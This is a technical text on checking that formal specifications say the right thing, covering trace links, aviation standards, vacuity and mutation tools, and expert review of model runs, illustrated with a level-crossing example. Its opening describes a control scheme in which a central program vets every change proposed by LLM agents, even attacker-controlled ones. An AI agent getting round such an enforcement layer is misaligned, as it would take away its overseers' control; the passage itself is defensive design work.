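*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. In Sterling's proposal, a human expert describes a field in an ontology, a structured account of its things, processes and roles. A language model then converts the ontology into a domain module, code that includes the system's invariants. Sterling has built such modules for healthcare billing and for the disclosure of security flaws.

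The agents cannot change the shared state directly. They submit proposed changes to a central program, which accepts a change only if every invariant still holds and records each decision in a log that nobody can edit. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each sees only its own part of the system, together they can overspend by $5,000. The central program receives both proposals and can reject one. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls the agents.

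The proof does not cover whether the invariants are right. Sterling puts badly specified invariants out of scope and states that the system would still enforce them. If someone wrote the budget rule as a limit on each payment instead of on the total, the central program would approve both payments, and the log would record that every invariant held. The paper also leaves liveness to later work, so a system that rejected every proposal could satisfy the paper's guarantees.

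Sterling has experts write only the ontology from the start, because several studies found that language models are worse at this than people. The model derives the agents' roles and the invariants. The paper relies on Sterling's own experience that models do this well, and doesn't test how often they get an invariant wrong. An expert in healthcare billing who approved the ontology would therefore still have to check the invariants in the generated code, which is not written in billing terms.

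## Linking formulas to requirements and assumptions

To check an invariant, an expert who can read it also needs to know which requirement it should express and which facts about the world it relies on. Engineers record this with trace links, which connect each formula to the requirement sentence it came from and the assumptions it relies on. Reviewers can then look for gaps between documents as well as errors within one. In the level crossing example, they could use the links to find the missing rule about reopening the gate and the outdated train speed.

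### Three kinds of statement

In 2000 Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who also found the errors in Chord, published a reference model that separates three kinds of statement:

- the requirement R is what people want to be true in the world, such as that the gate is down whenever a train is on the road;
- the assumptions W describe how the world behaves whatever the controller does, such as how fast trains run;
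- the specification S describes what the controller must do with the signals it receives and the commands it sends.

The model requires that W, S ⊢ R, which means that R follows logically from W and S together. R corresponds to what Dalrymple and colleagues call a safety specification, W corresponds to their world model, and S describes the controller.

Zave recounts in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that the model condensed work that began in 1992. She writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing", so R should mention trains and gates but not the controller's internal variables. S has the opposite restriction, so it cannot mention `train_in`, because the crossing's controller cannot sense the road. Suppose a second sensor, beyond the road, detects when a train has cleared it. S then requires the controller to send `lower` when the first sensor detects a train,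 and not to send `raise` until the second sensor reports that the train has gone. W has to connect the sensors to real trains and the commands to the real gate.

Different people have to judge each kind of statement. The people responsible for safety have to judge R, because it states what the railway wants. People who know the trains, the track and the gate's motor have to judge W, and the engineers who will build the controller have to judge S. A computer can check only whether R follows from W and S.

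A later paper, *The Engineering Roles of Requirements and Specification*, criticizes the model for not explaining how to use these distinctions to help assure that a system is valid. The criticism is fair, because reviewers can see from the formula W, S ⊢ R which statements to check but not how to check them.

### A false assumption at Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One crew member and one passenger died. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, describes the conditions that had to be met before the aircraft's braking devices could operate.

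Two of these devices, thrust reversers and ground spoilers (panels that destroy the wings' lift), are dangerous in flight. The aircraft therefore had to determine from sensor readings whether it was on the ground. The spoilers deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the spoiler or reverser conditions.

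The crew expected sudden changes of wind, so they flew about 20 knots above the recommended speed and banked the aircraft against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 m from its start. The left gear touched nine seconds and 755 m later, with 1,275 m of wet runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots.

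Proving that this logic never deploys the spoilers in flight requires assuming that if the sensors indicate ground contact, the aircraft is on the ground. Proving that the spoilers are available after landing requires the converse, that if the aircraft is on the ground, the sensors indicate ground contact. The converse was false for those nine seconds. Someone who recorded only that "the sensors show when the aircraft is on the ground" could easily have missed that these are two separate assumptions.

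A pilot might have noticed that the assumption could be false. According to another University of Bielefeld page, touching down on one wheel, which made it false, was apparently company practice for landing in a crosswind.

The accident report gives the crew's decisions and actions as the cause. The tailwind exceeded the operating limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The report adds that the design of the braking logic affected what the crew could do, and so did the manual, which had too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing. So although the assumption was false, correcting it might not have prevented the crash.

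### A register for the level crossing

To put assumptions in front of people who can judge them, a team can keep a register of requirements, formulas and assumptions. It works in four steps:

1. Number each requirement, and write it in the words of the people who want it.
2. Link each requirement to the formulas that express it, and each formula back to its requirement.
3. Record each assumption with its source, an owner who would hear of a change, and an expiry condition, which is an event after which someone must check the assumption again.
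4. Review the orphans, which are entries that lack a link in either direction.

For the crossing, the requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Formula | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| R1. The gate is down whenever a train is on the road | `G(train_in → gate_down)` | W1 to W4 |
| R2. The road reopens after the train has gone | none | not yet known |

And the assumptions like this:

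| Assumption | Source | Owner | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1. No train exceeds 40 m/s | The line's speed limit | Operations manager | The limit or the trains change |
| W2. The gate closes within 10 seconds of the command | Manufacturer's test | Maintenance engineer | Someone replaces the motor, or a yearly test takes longer |
| W3. The first sensor detects every train 600 m before the road | Site survey | Signaling engineer | Someone moves the sensor |
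| W4. The second sensor reports a train gone only when all of it has cleared the road | Installation test | Signaling engineer | Someone moves or replaces the sensor |

Error C, the missing rule about reopening the gate, appears as an empty cell beside R2, so a reader can find it without knowing logic. But the cell exists only because someone thought of reopening the road and wrote R2 down.

Error D appears when the speed limit rises to 70 m/s. The source of W1 has changed, so its owner follows the link to R1 and asks for a new proof, which fails because the train now arrives before the gate has closed. With a sensor at 600 m and a closing time of 10 seconds, the original argument works for speeds up to 60 m/s. The owner could record this limit beside W1, so that people planning a faster service know when they will need to move the sensor. None of this happens if the person who raises the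 speed limit doesn't know about the register, so the speed-limit document and W1 need to link to each other.

A formula can also be an orphan if it has no requirement. Someone may have forgotten to record the requirement, or the formula may be a leftover that nobody wants. For example, the rule that raises the gate after ten minutes has no requirement in the register. Asking who wanted it, and why, could reveal that it conflicts with R1 when a train stalls on the road.

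A proof tool can sometimes do part of this search. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on seL4's forum, all the C code in the file that the kernel's proof covers is either proved, covered by an explicit assumption, or never called. The proof fails if any code fits none of these cases. This check catches code that was overlooked, but it doesn't detect missing requirements.

### Whether links help developers

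Links take time to create and maintain. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, tested whether they help people change a program. The 71 participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so the results would depend less on programming skill. With links, they were on average 24 percent faster and produced 50 percent more correct solutions.

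This is good evidence that links help people work out what a change affects, which is the task in error D, where someone has to find everything that depended on the old speed limit after it changes. The experiment provides little evidence that links help with misformalizations, because the participants did not have to decide whether a formula meant the same as the sentence linked to it.

### How seL4 publishes its assumptions

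The seL4 developers publish their assumptions in ordinary technical language, for readers with no expertise in formal verification. They argue that an exhaustive list is an advantage because people need to examine only a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The assumptions about the machine interface also appear in formal logic within the proofs.

seL4's list of assumptions explains what some of them mean for users. For example, the proof assumes that devices with direct access to memory behave well, so seL4's developers say that the drivers for these devices must be formally verified for the proof to carry over to the whole system. Someone who adds a network card with an unverified driver may make this assumption false without changing the kernel. Because the assumption depends on what each user installs, the developers cannot name who is responsible for it, and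 each user needs their own register of assumptions.

The developers also disclose where the list itself could be incomplete, so outside experts know where to look. The kernel manages virtual memory, which separates programs from one another but can also affect how the kernel reaches its own memory. To address this, the developers prove that the kernel meets certain conditions. The proof checker does not force them to include every necessary condition, and they tell readers "you have to trust us" that none is missing or wrong.

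A reader also needs to know which version of a system the assumptions apply to. Not every proved property of seL4 holds for every processor and configuration, and the developers keep a separate list of the configurations they have verified. They also warn that users may expect behavior that the proved properties do not capture. In the reference model, this means a user's requirements, R, may be stronger than the properties proved.

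### What aviation standards demand

Aviation regulators expect makers of airliner software to trace requirements through to the code. The main standard, DO-178C, came out in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Developers start from system requirements, refine them into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and then write the code. At each step, they must show that every requirement leads to something at the next level down, and that everything at that level serves a requirement above it.

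Some requirements, called derived requirements, legitimately have no parent and usually come from a design decision. Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010) describe a proposed version of the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. They note that formal methods cannot show that a derived requirement is correct or has a reason to exist, so people have to review it. The proposal also required developers to describe and justify every assumption behind a formal analysis.

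Testers measure structural coverage, which means checking which parts of the code their tests have run. Code that never runs may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot (2013) explain in *Testing or Formal Verification*:

- prove each requirement completely, and know, understand and justify all the assumptions;
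- show that the requirements state an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output;
- show that no output in the code depends on an input it should not depend on;
- find code that traces to no requirement, by review or by analysis that is not formal.

The second activity could find error C even if nobody had written down R2. A reviewer who looked for the conditions that require the controller's output command `raise` would find none. But this check only works for outputs that the controller already has. If the crossing also needed a warning bell and nobody had thought of one, the reviewer would have no output to check. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements.

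Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests for software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Engineers write the low-level requirements as formulas, and a tool tries to prove that each function in the code satisfies them. People then check by hand that the formulas accurately give the value of every output under every condition. They also verify every assumption made for the proof.

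Some assumptions can be proved. Dassault's flight-control software contains a few hundred conditions that must hold for it to work properly, such as limits on the numbers that go into a calculation. Engineers used to justify them by hand. In an experiment with automated tools, one method proved about 85 percent of them and another proved the rest. This approach suits assumptions that one part of a program makes about another, but it can't establish facts about the physical world, such as how fast trains run.

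The standards leave a gap because tracing software back to a requirement cannot correct the requirement. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides, notes that the previous version, DO-178B, covers verification but not validation and takes the system requirements as an input. Moy and Ledinot report that nobody has attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. The deaths at Warsaw in 1993 do not contradict this, because the spoilers and reversers operated as their stated conditions required.

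In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller show what evidence for a certifier could look like. They apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one flight guidance system. The studies are illustrations and do not amount to a complete certification.

### When the link leads to the wrong formula

The main weakness of tracing is that a formula can be linked to its source without expressing it correctly. If R1 links to `G(train_in → F gate_down)`, the faulty rule with the extra `F`, a search for orphans will find nothing wrong, because each has a link to the other. A register with no missing links might even make reviewers less suspicious.

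Reviewers therefore have to compare each formula with its source. Brown and colleagues describe testing whether the formula is a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement, meaning that every run the formula permits also satisfies the requirement. A formula that keeps the gate down for five extra seconds passes this test, but the faulty rule fails because it lets the gate close too late. They warn that the test may be hard to apply if the informal sentence and the formula are very different. A writer can help by adding a precise English statement between the two, so that reviewers can check two small steps instead of one large one.

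Another method is to write out why W and S are enough to guarantee R. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses such satisfaction arguments, and the practice of questioning requirements and assumptions, among Jackson's contributions. For the crossing, the argument would tie each step of the original proof to an assumption. W1 and W3 give the train's shortest travel time, W2 gives the gate's longest closing time, and W4 supports the claim that the gate stays down until the train has gone.

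A reviewer can then compare this argument with the assumptions used in the computer's proof. If the controller always finishes closing the gate before reopening it, the faulty rule can be proved without the speed limit or the distance to the sensor, because the rule holds whether or not the gate closes before the train arrives. W1 would then be an orphan. A signaling engineer who learned that the crossing's safety did not depend on train speed would know something was wrong, even if they couldn't read the formula.

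## Automatic checks for empty, contradictory or weak specifications

A computer can find some faults in a specification without anyone comparing it with its source. It can detect things that nobody could want, such as a rule that is true whatever happens, but it cannot determine what the railway requires. The first checks below need only the formulas, and the last also need a complete model and a working controller.

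### Satisfiability

A formula is satisfiable if it is true of at least one trace, and valid if it is true of every trace. No system can meet an unsatisfiable requirement, and proving that a system meets a valid one establishes nothing, because every system does. Kristin Rozier and Moshe Vardi point out in *LTL satisfiability checking* that a requirement of either kind is certainly a mistake. A tool checks for both by searching for a trace on which the formula is true and another on which it is false.

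Their example of a valid property is `G(b₁ → F b₂)`, where b₁ and b₂ are logically equivalent. At the crossing, b₁ might be "the gate is fully closed" and b₂ "the road is blocked", in a model where "blocked" means "the gate is fully closed". The formula is true on every trace because `F` ("eventually") includes the present. It looks like a real requirement because the two names differ.

The tool should also test all the requirements together, because requirements that are satisfiable individually can still contradict each other. In the worst case, the known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formulas, but they can easily handle rules as short as the crossing's. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a formula is correct. The faulty rule `G(train_in → F gate_down)` passes because it is true on some traces and false on others.

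### Consistency of the assumptions

Contradictory assumptions are dangerous because they make proofs succeed that should fail. Suppose that after the speed limit rises, someone adds to the world model that an express passes the sensor at 70 m/s every morning, but forgets to delete the assumption that no train exceeds 40 m/s. The new proof should fail, because the express reaches the road before the gate has closed. But it succeeds, because no run satisfies both assumptions, so no run can break the rule, even if the controller does nothing.

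The usual test for contradictory assumptions is to have the verifier try to prove `false` from them. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. This typically takes one more run of the verifier. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) use the test in *DafnyCert* on programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to the code. They warn that it can miss contradictions, because an automatic prover sometimes fails to prove statements that follow from the assumptions.

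A failed attempt to prove `false` is therefore only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent. A single run in which every assumption holds proves that they are, and for the crossing, simulating one train would be enough. But consistent assumptions can still be untrue, like the one about the landing sensors at Warsaw.

### Realizability

A specification is realizable if some controller could satisfy it under any behavior of the environment that the assumptions allow. Satisfiability is a weaker condition that requires only one possible run to meet the specification, even if that run depends on the environment behaving favorably.

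The rule that raises the gate after ten minutes is satisfiable together with `G(train_in → gate_down)`, because most trains clear the road before then. But the rules conflict when a train stalls on the road, and no controller can prevent a stall, so the pair is unrealizable.

Rozier and Vardi describe realizability as a stronger check than inherent vacuity, a group of tests that also need no model of the system but miss many errors. However, the worst-case time to check realizability for linear temporal logic grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, so engineers often use only simpler kinds of formula.

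A realizability check can catch requirements that are too strong, but not ones that are too weak, because a weaker specification is easier to realize. When a specification is realizable, the tool can often construct a controller that satisfies it, and engineers should inspect that controller. For the crossing's one-line rule, the simplest controller keeps the gate down forever. Anyone who saw this would notice that a rule about reopening the gate was missing (error C).

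### Vacuity

Once a property holds in a model, the next check is whether every part of the property matters. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa said that a subformula ψ does not affect a formula φ in a model if replacing ψ with any other formula leaves the truth of φ unchanged. A true property with such a subformula passes vacuously. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the check to more expressive logics and argued for examining formulas in finer detail than the original method did.

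Nobody can try every replacement, but one is often enough. In `G(train_in → gate_down)`, `gate_down` appears once, on the right of the arrow, so replacing it with a stricter condition can only make the rule harder to satisfy. The strictest condition is `false`, so if the rule holds with `false`, it holds with any replacement. Substituting `false` gives `G(train_in → false)`, which is the same as `G(¬train_in)`, or "no train is ever on the road". If the verifier can prove this, the original rule passed only because no train ever crosses in the model.

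The same method applies to `train_in`, except that the most demanding replacement is `true`, because the condition is on the left of the arrow. This gives `G(gate_down)`. If it holds, the gate is always down and the rule does not depend on trains.

Examining both sides can expose the extra `F`. Replacing `train_in` with `true` in the faulty rule gives `G F gate_down`, which means that the gate comes down again and again. If the model guarantees that another train will always come, this formula is true, and the tool reports that the faulty rule does not depend on when trains are on the road. If trains may stop running, the gate may stay up after the last one, so the check misses the error.

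Each replacement needs another verification run, but for one widely used temporal logic a thorough check adds very little time. In 1997 Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. They were summarizing one laboratory's experience with hardware, so the figure may not apply to models of railways or people.

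Later work also contradicts the "always". Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not consider every vacuous pass a problem. A rule about a second track, for example, might pass vacuously because the railway has not built the track yet. They also note that some definitions of vacuity are slow to check, so a user can wait a long time for results that do not matter.

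In January 2022, Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) that would have let someone spend the same money twice. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that part of the contract's specification was vacuous and that manual inspection had missed this.

The vacuity check misses Error B, the world model in which trains wait until the gate is down. With a working controller, the gate closes and the waiting train then enters, so `G(¬train_in)` is false. `G(gate_down)` is also false, because the gate reopens. Both parts of the rule therefore matter, and the tool reports nothing. The rule becomes vacuous only if the controller is broken, so finding the error requires breaking the controller on purpose.

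### Mutating the system

Mutation testing makes a small change to a system and runs the verification again. If the proof now fails, the specification covers the part that changed and has "killed" the changed system, or mutant. If the proof still passes, the mutant survives, and the specification may not depend on that part.

The mutation that would expose error B is deleting the command that lowers the gate. The proof should then fail, as it would in a correct world model, but with error B it still passes. An engineer who saw the crossing proved "safe" without a working gate would know that something else in the model was preventing the collision.

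Other mutations expose other errors. The table shows the verification results after three changes to the controller, assuming that trains run several minutes apart. In every column except the last, the specification also requires the gate to reopen after each train.

| Change to the controller | No errors | Extra `F` | Trains wait (B) | No reopening rule (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never send `lower` | fails | fails | passes | fails |
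| Send every command a minute late | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Never send `raise` | fails | fails | fails | passes |

Each "passes" is a warning. No single change exposes all three errors, so a tool has to try many.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this for Dafny. It uses 40 kinds of mutation, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another or deleting a statement. Thirty come from tools for other languages, and ten from mistakes that Dafny programmers had corrected. The team applied them to 794 programs and obtained 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification killed 82 percent of its mutants, excluding invalid programs and those the verifier could not decide in time.

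More than 11,000 of the survivors were in methods (named pieces of a program) that had a postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the method finishes. The team read 284 of these, from 24 programs. Of the 284:

- 77 pointed to weak specifications, five in all;
- 157 behaved exactly like the original program, so no specification could have killed them;
- 50 were inconclusive.

One of the weak specifications was for a method that inserts a value into a sorted tree. It required the result to be a valid tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that did nothing would pass. Another was for a method that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, so an empty result would always pass. The paper calls all five specifications "real-world", but language models had generated four of the programs for an earlier study.

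The reading took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes per mutant. At that rate, reading all 11,000 would take over 300 hours, and most of that time would probably go to harmless ones. Amaral and colleagues suggest checking each new component as developers write it, which keeps the number of mutants manageable.

A safety specification will also have survivors that behave differently but are acceptable. A crossing controller that sends `lower` three seconds late is still safe, because the gate closes two seconds before the fastest train arrives. A person has to recognize that the rule correctly permits this delay.

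### IronSpec and mutating the specification

Goldweber and colleagues change the specification while keeping the program the same. IronSpec, their extension to Dafny, makes a small change to a formula and checks whether the existing proof still works. If it does, and the changed specification is stricter than the original, then the program does more than the original requires, and the developer has to decide whether the specification should require it too.

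Specifications are shorter than programs, so they have fewer mutants. A computer can also discard many of these. It first removes mutants that are equivalent to or weaker than the original, since a weaker one is bound to pass. It then removes those that make the specification vacuous, and finally those for which the full proof fails. If one remaining mutant implies another, the developer sees only the stronger one.

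This works well on the crossing's extra `F`. Deleting the `F` makes the rule stricter, and a correct controller still satisfies it. The only runs the stricter rule newly forbids are those in which a train crosses while the gate is open and the gate closes later. The developer only has to decide whether those runs are acceptable.

IronSpec has two other parts. A sanity checker examines the text of each method's specification, without running a proof, and raises its most serious warning if the postconditions ignore the input entirely or don't constrain the output at all. Developers can also write spec-testing proofs, which resemble unit tests. For each one, the developer chooses a particular input and output and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects them. For example, a specification of sorting should reject [42, 500] as the result of sorting [42, 1, 500], but one that requires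 only an ordered result accepts it. If the proof fails, the developer tries to prove the opposite, and a successful proof confirms a bug in the specification.

The team tested 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems. They found ten bugs, at least one in each real system, and the systems' developers confirmed them.

| System | Purpose | Bugs | First clue | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
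| AWS Encryption SDK | Encrypts data | 2 | Sanity checker | Encryption or decryption could return a single zero byte for any input |
| TrueSat | Solves logical formulas | 2 | Sanity checker | A method could ignore its input; another left part of its output free |
| Eth2.0 | Specifies part of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Sanity checker | Part of the output could take any value |
| QBFT | Lets computers agree on the next block | 3 | Spec-testing proofs | The attacker was too limited in one way and too free in others |
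| DVT | Shares a validator's duties among computers | 1 | Mutation | The model was too vague about what an attacker could create |
| daisy-nfsd | Stores files | 1 | Mutation | Two operations could always return an error |

The QBFT bugs are the most relevant to world models, because they were in the model of an attacker. The protocol is meant to work even if some computers are malicious. The model allowed a malicious computer to copy signatures from some messages but not others. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed an attack. The attack relied on a second error, which let the attacker use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The proof had originally passed because the first error blocked the attack that the second allowed. Fixing only the second error would have left the attacker too weak.

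Mutation on the small specifications took seconds. On QBFT and DVT it took between 80 and 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers, because checking the whole QBFT proof once can take about an hour. People then had to interpret the results, which for daisy-nfsd took someone without special knowledge of the system an hour or two. The system's developers already knew of the weakness. Writing a full set of spec-testing proofs took from a few hours to several days.

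The team considers 13 of the 61 surviving mutations false alarms. Eleven of these further restricted QBFT's attacker, and a system that is safe against one attacker is also safe against a weaker one. The proof would have passed even with no attacker. This observation still led the team to ask whether the attacker was already too weak, so it was more useful than the term "false alarm" suggests.

A developer who writes a spec-testing proof has to think of the bad case, which many people in the experiments with games failed to do. Mutation can suggest the case, and some tools go further by generating whole runs for experts to judge.

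### Newer tools for Dafny, Verus and Lean

DafnyCert addresses the main problem with mutation, which is that some mutants survive because they behave like the original. It applies to methods that always return the same output for the same input. Silva and colleagues define four verdicts in terms of X, the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition (the condition under which a method may be used), and A(x), the set of outputs that the specification allows for input x.

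| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong | X is not empty, and A(x) contains exactly one output for every x in X |
| Weak | A(x) contains more than one output for some x in X |
| Vacuous | X is empty |
| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some x in X |

DafnyCert shows that a specification is strong by proving, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same output. It shows that a specification is weak by finding a mutant (an altered version of the code) that passes verification but gives a different output from the original on some input. One method in the tests was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. A mutant that always returned 0 passed verification, although the original returned 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

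The tool settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically, in 58 hours of computing time, and the team completed the rest separately. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 weak. In one of the two collections of methods, human annotators had judged 185 specifications to be strong, but 19 of those turned out to be weak. The methods are small benchmark problems, and the team expects industrial code to be harder.

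A weak verdict points to a flaw when a problem has only one right answer, as the ladder problem does. It is not necessarily bad for a safety specification, which should leave engineers free to choose among safe designs. The crossing's rule is weak by this definition because it allows the gate to close either 5 or 20 seconds early. A weak verdict is useful in an audit only when someone judges whether the alternative behavior is acceptable.

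Other tools test specifications on concrete cases, which takes less work than proving something about all cases. Specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, do not normally run as code, so *Verus-SpecGym* compiles them into executable checks and runs them on hidden tests. For Lean, Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* describes property-based testing, which tries a property on many generated inputs. The method flagged about 10 percent of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

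*Evaluating LLM-driven User Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2024) describes how tests can measure a specification's correctness and completeness. A specification is correct if the reference program satisfies it on every test, and complete to the extent that it rejects faulty versions of that program. A rule that accepts everything is therefore correct but not at all complete. Both measures require a reference program that does what people want, and there may not be one for a new safety rule.

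Deriving the tests from the specification does not remove this problem. *DSpec2Test* (Pinto and Faria, 2026) generates tests for Dafny programs from their specifications alone. These tests can find faults in a program, but if the specification is wrong, the tests repeat its mistake, and it goes undetected unless a person notices that an expected result is absurd.

### Consistent specifications of the wrong thing

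All these checks compare formal texts with one another or with a program, so they can't detect a specification that is consistent, realizable and strong but describes the wrong thing. Silva and colleagues found one specification that human annotators had labeled weak, although DafnyCert proved that it allowed exactly one output for each input. The annotators were right to reject it, because the output was not what the task called for.

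Mutation also cannot detect a mistake that the program and the specification share. If a programmer misunderstands a requirement and writes both the program and the specification to match that misunderstanding, changing either one makes the proof fail, just as it would if both were right.

Error D, the outdated speed limit, passes every check. A model with trains travelling at up to 40 m/s is consistent, and all three controller changes listed in the crossing's table make the proof fail, as they should. A computer could detect the error only if someone gave it the new speed.

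Automatic checks can also miss a symbol with the wrong meaning. Suppose that `gate_down` is true when the controller has sent the `lower` command, rather than when the gate has closed. The rule is still satisfiable and realizable, trains still cross in the model, and deleting the command still breaks the proof. But if the motor fails, the formula is true while the gate is up. To find this error, someone has to check what the signal is connected to.

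## Running the model and showing examples to experts

Automatic checks can show that a rule is consistent and strict, but not that it is the right rule. To check that, a team can run the model, or have a computer produce examples of what the specification allows, and ask experts whether the behavior is acceptable instead of asking them to read the formal text. A signaling engineer can often tell whether a rule is right by watching what happens at the modeled crossing, even without understanding the formula.

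### Animators, simulated devices and model finders

An animator runs a model one step at a time. In the languages B and Event-B, a modeler describes a system as variables and events that change them, and each event has a condition for when it can happen. ProB, an animator from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, lists the events that are possible in the current state. The user picks one and sees the new state. An event missing from the list can also reveal an error. An engineer who tried to send a train through the crossing at 70 m/s and found no such event would have discovered error D, the outdated speed limit.

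PVSio-web takes a model written for PVS, a theorem prover, and shows users a picture of the device instead of the model's variables. Oladimeji, Masci and colleagues explain in *PVSio-web* that a designer loads a picture of the device's controls, marks the areas that should respond, and links them to the formal model. When a nurse clicks a button in the picture, PVSio-web evaluates the matching function and shows the result on the pictured display.

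With a model finder such as Alloy, the user supplies formulas instead of choosing each step, and the tool searches for an example in which all the formulas hold. It searches only up to a chosen number of objects, called the scope. *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008) warns that a counterexample may still exist in a larger scope. For example, with a scope of one train, Alloy could not show a second train arriving as the gate rises behind the first.

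What the expert sees depends on which formal texts the tool runs. Animating the crossing's controller with its world model shows what that controller does. If the controller is correct, the gate always closes in time and reopens afterwards, so the animation doesn't reveal two errors in the specification, the extra `F` (error A) and the missing rule about reopening (error C). To find them, the team has to leave out the controller and ask the tool for runs that the specification allows.

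### A session at the level crossing

Suppose a modeler runs such a tool for a signaling engineer. The modeler has loaded the faulty rule, `G(train_in → F gate_down)`, but the engineer sees only a drawing of the track, the road and the gate.

They first choose a scenario in which one train crosses the road. The modeler has to state this because otherwise the tool could return a run with no trains, which trivially satisfies the rule.

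Before seeing the run, the engineer writes down a prediction that the gate will be down before the train reaches the road and will stay down until the train has passed. Without a written prediction, the engineer could easily find a reason afterwards to accept an odd run.

The modeler then starts the tool, which returns this run:

| Time | Train | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | approaching | up |
| 3 s | enters the road | up |
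| 6 s | clears the road | up |
| 8 s | gone | fully closed |

The engineer sees at once that the train has crossed an open road. The engineer only has to recognize this run, whereas participants in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had to invent such runs themselves.

Finally, they have to explain the surprise. The fault could be in the rule, the drawing or the engineer's prediction, so they shouldn't change anything until they know which. The modeler checks the run against the rule. `train_in` is true from second 3 to second 6. Because `gate_down` becomes true later, at second 8, `F gate_down` holds throughout the crossing. The rule therefore allows the run, but the engineer is certain that the railway must not allow it. They delete the `F`, search again, and confirm that the run has disappeared. They also save the run as a test, so that anyone who later edits the rule will notice if it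 allows the run again.

With the corrected rule loaded, the engineer asks for another example. This time the gate closes before the train arrives and never opens again, which exposes error C. The engineer could easily miss the error if the display stopped once the train had gone, because the gate should be closed until then. A tool can represent an endless run as a beginning followed by a loop, and here the loop is a single state with no train and the gate closed.

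An expert's feedback also depends on what the modeler asks. An engineer asked "is this safe?" may correctly answer yes without mentioning that no car can ever cross. Asking "would you accept this?" invites that objection.

### Which examples to show

The examples that a model finder produces first depend on its search algorithm, and people don't look at many. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, recorded about 41,000 searches by students in a formal-methods course. When students viewed more than one example, they viewed a median of 5 and rarely more than 12.

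Showing experts only a few runs is a problem if bad runs are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of the runs a rule allows are dangerous and that a tool picks runs at random. The probability that n runs include at least one dangerous run is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 5 percent for 5 runs and 11 percent for 12. Reaching 95 percent would take 299 runs, so it is better to choose examples deliberately.

Typical examples show ordinary situations, such as a train at normal speed and a gate that closes on time. They help experts learn to read the display, and they reveal obvious errors. But the faulty rule and the correct rule both allow these situations, so the examples can't expose the extra `F`.

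Minimal examples contain only what the formulas require, so they are quick to read but can leave out what matters. For example, the smallest run that satisfies the crossing's rule has no train in it.

Borderline examples come in nearly identical pairs, one that the specification allows and one that it forbids. Bordeaux, a tool that Dyer and colleagues discuss, finds such pairs for Alloy. If a train enters the road at 3 seconds, the corrected rule allows a run in which the gate closes at 2.9 seconds and forbids one in which it closes at 3.1. An engineer who saw the allowed run would probably object that a tenth of a second is too little, and the team would have found another missing requirement, a safety margin.

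When a sentence has two candidate readings, φ and ψ, the most useful example is a run that one reading allows and the other forbids. The tool searches for a run that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ ("φ but not ψ") and for one that satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. If φ is the rule with the extra `F` and ψ is the rule without it, the first search returns a run like the one in the session, and the second finds nothing because ψ is stricter. If both searches provably had no solution, the two formulas would be equivalent and the expert would not need to choose between them.

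With k candidate readings that all differ, this method requires the expert to judge at most k − 1 runs, because each answer eliminates at least one reading. Some tools use the same idea to question users about code that an AI wrote. The method's weakness is that the correct reading may not be among the candidates. Small changes to the formula, like those IronSpec makes, can add readings that nobody had considered.

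Experts should also see runs that the specification forbids. If any of these are harmless, the specification is too strong, just as it is too weak if it allows a dangerous run. If someone had written `G gate_down`, every allowed run would be safe, but the forbidden runs would include ones where the gate rises after a train has left.

### Studies of model-finder output

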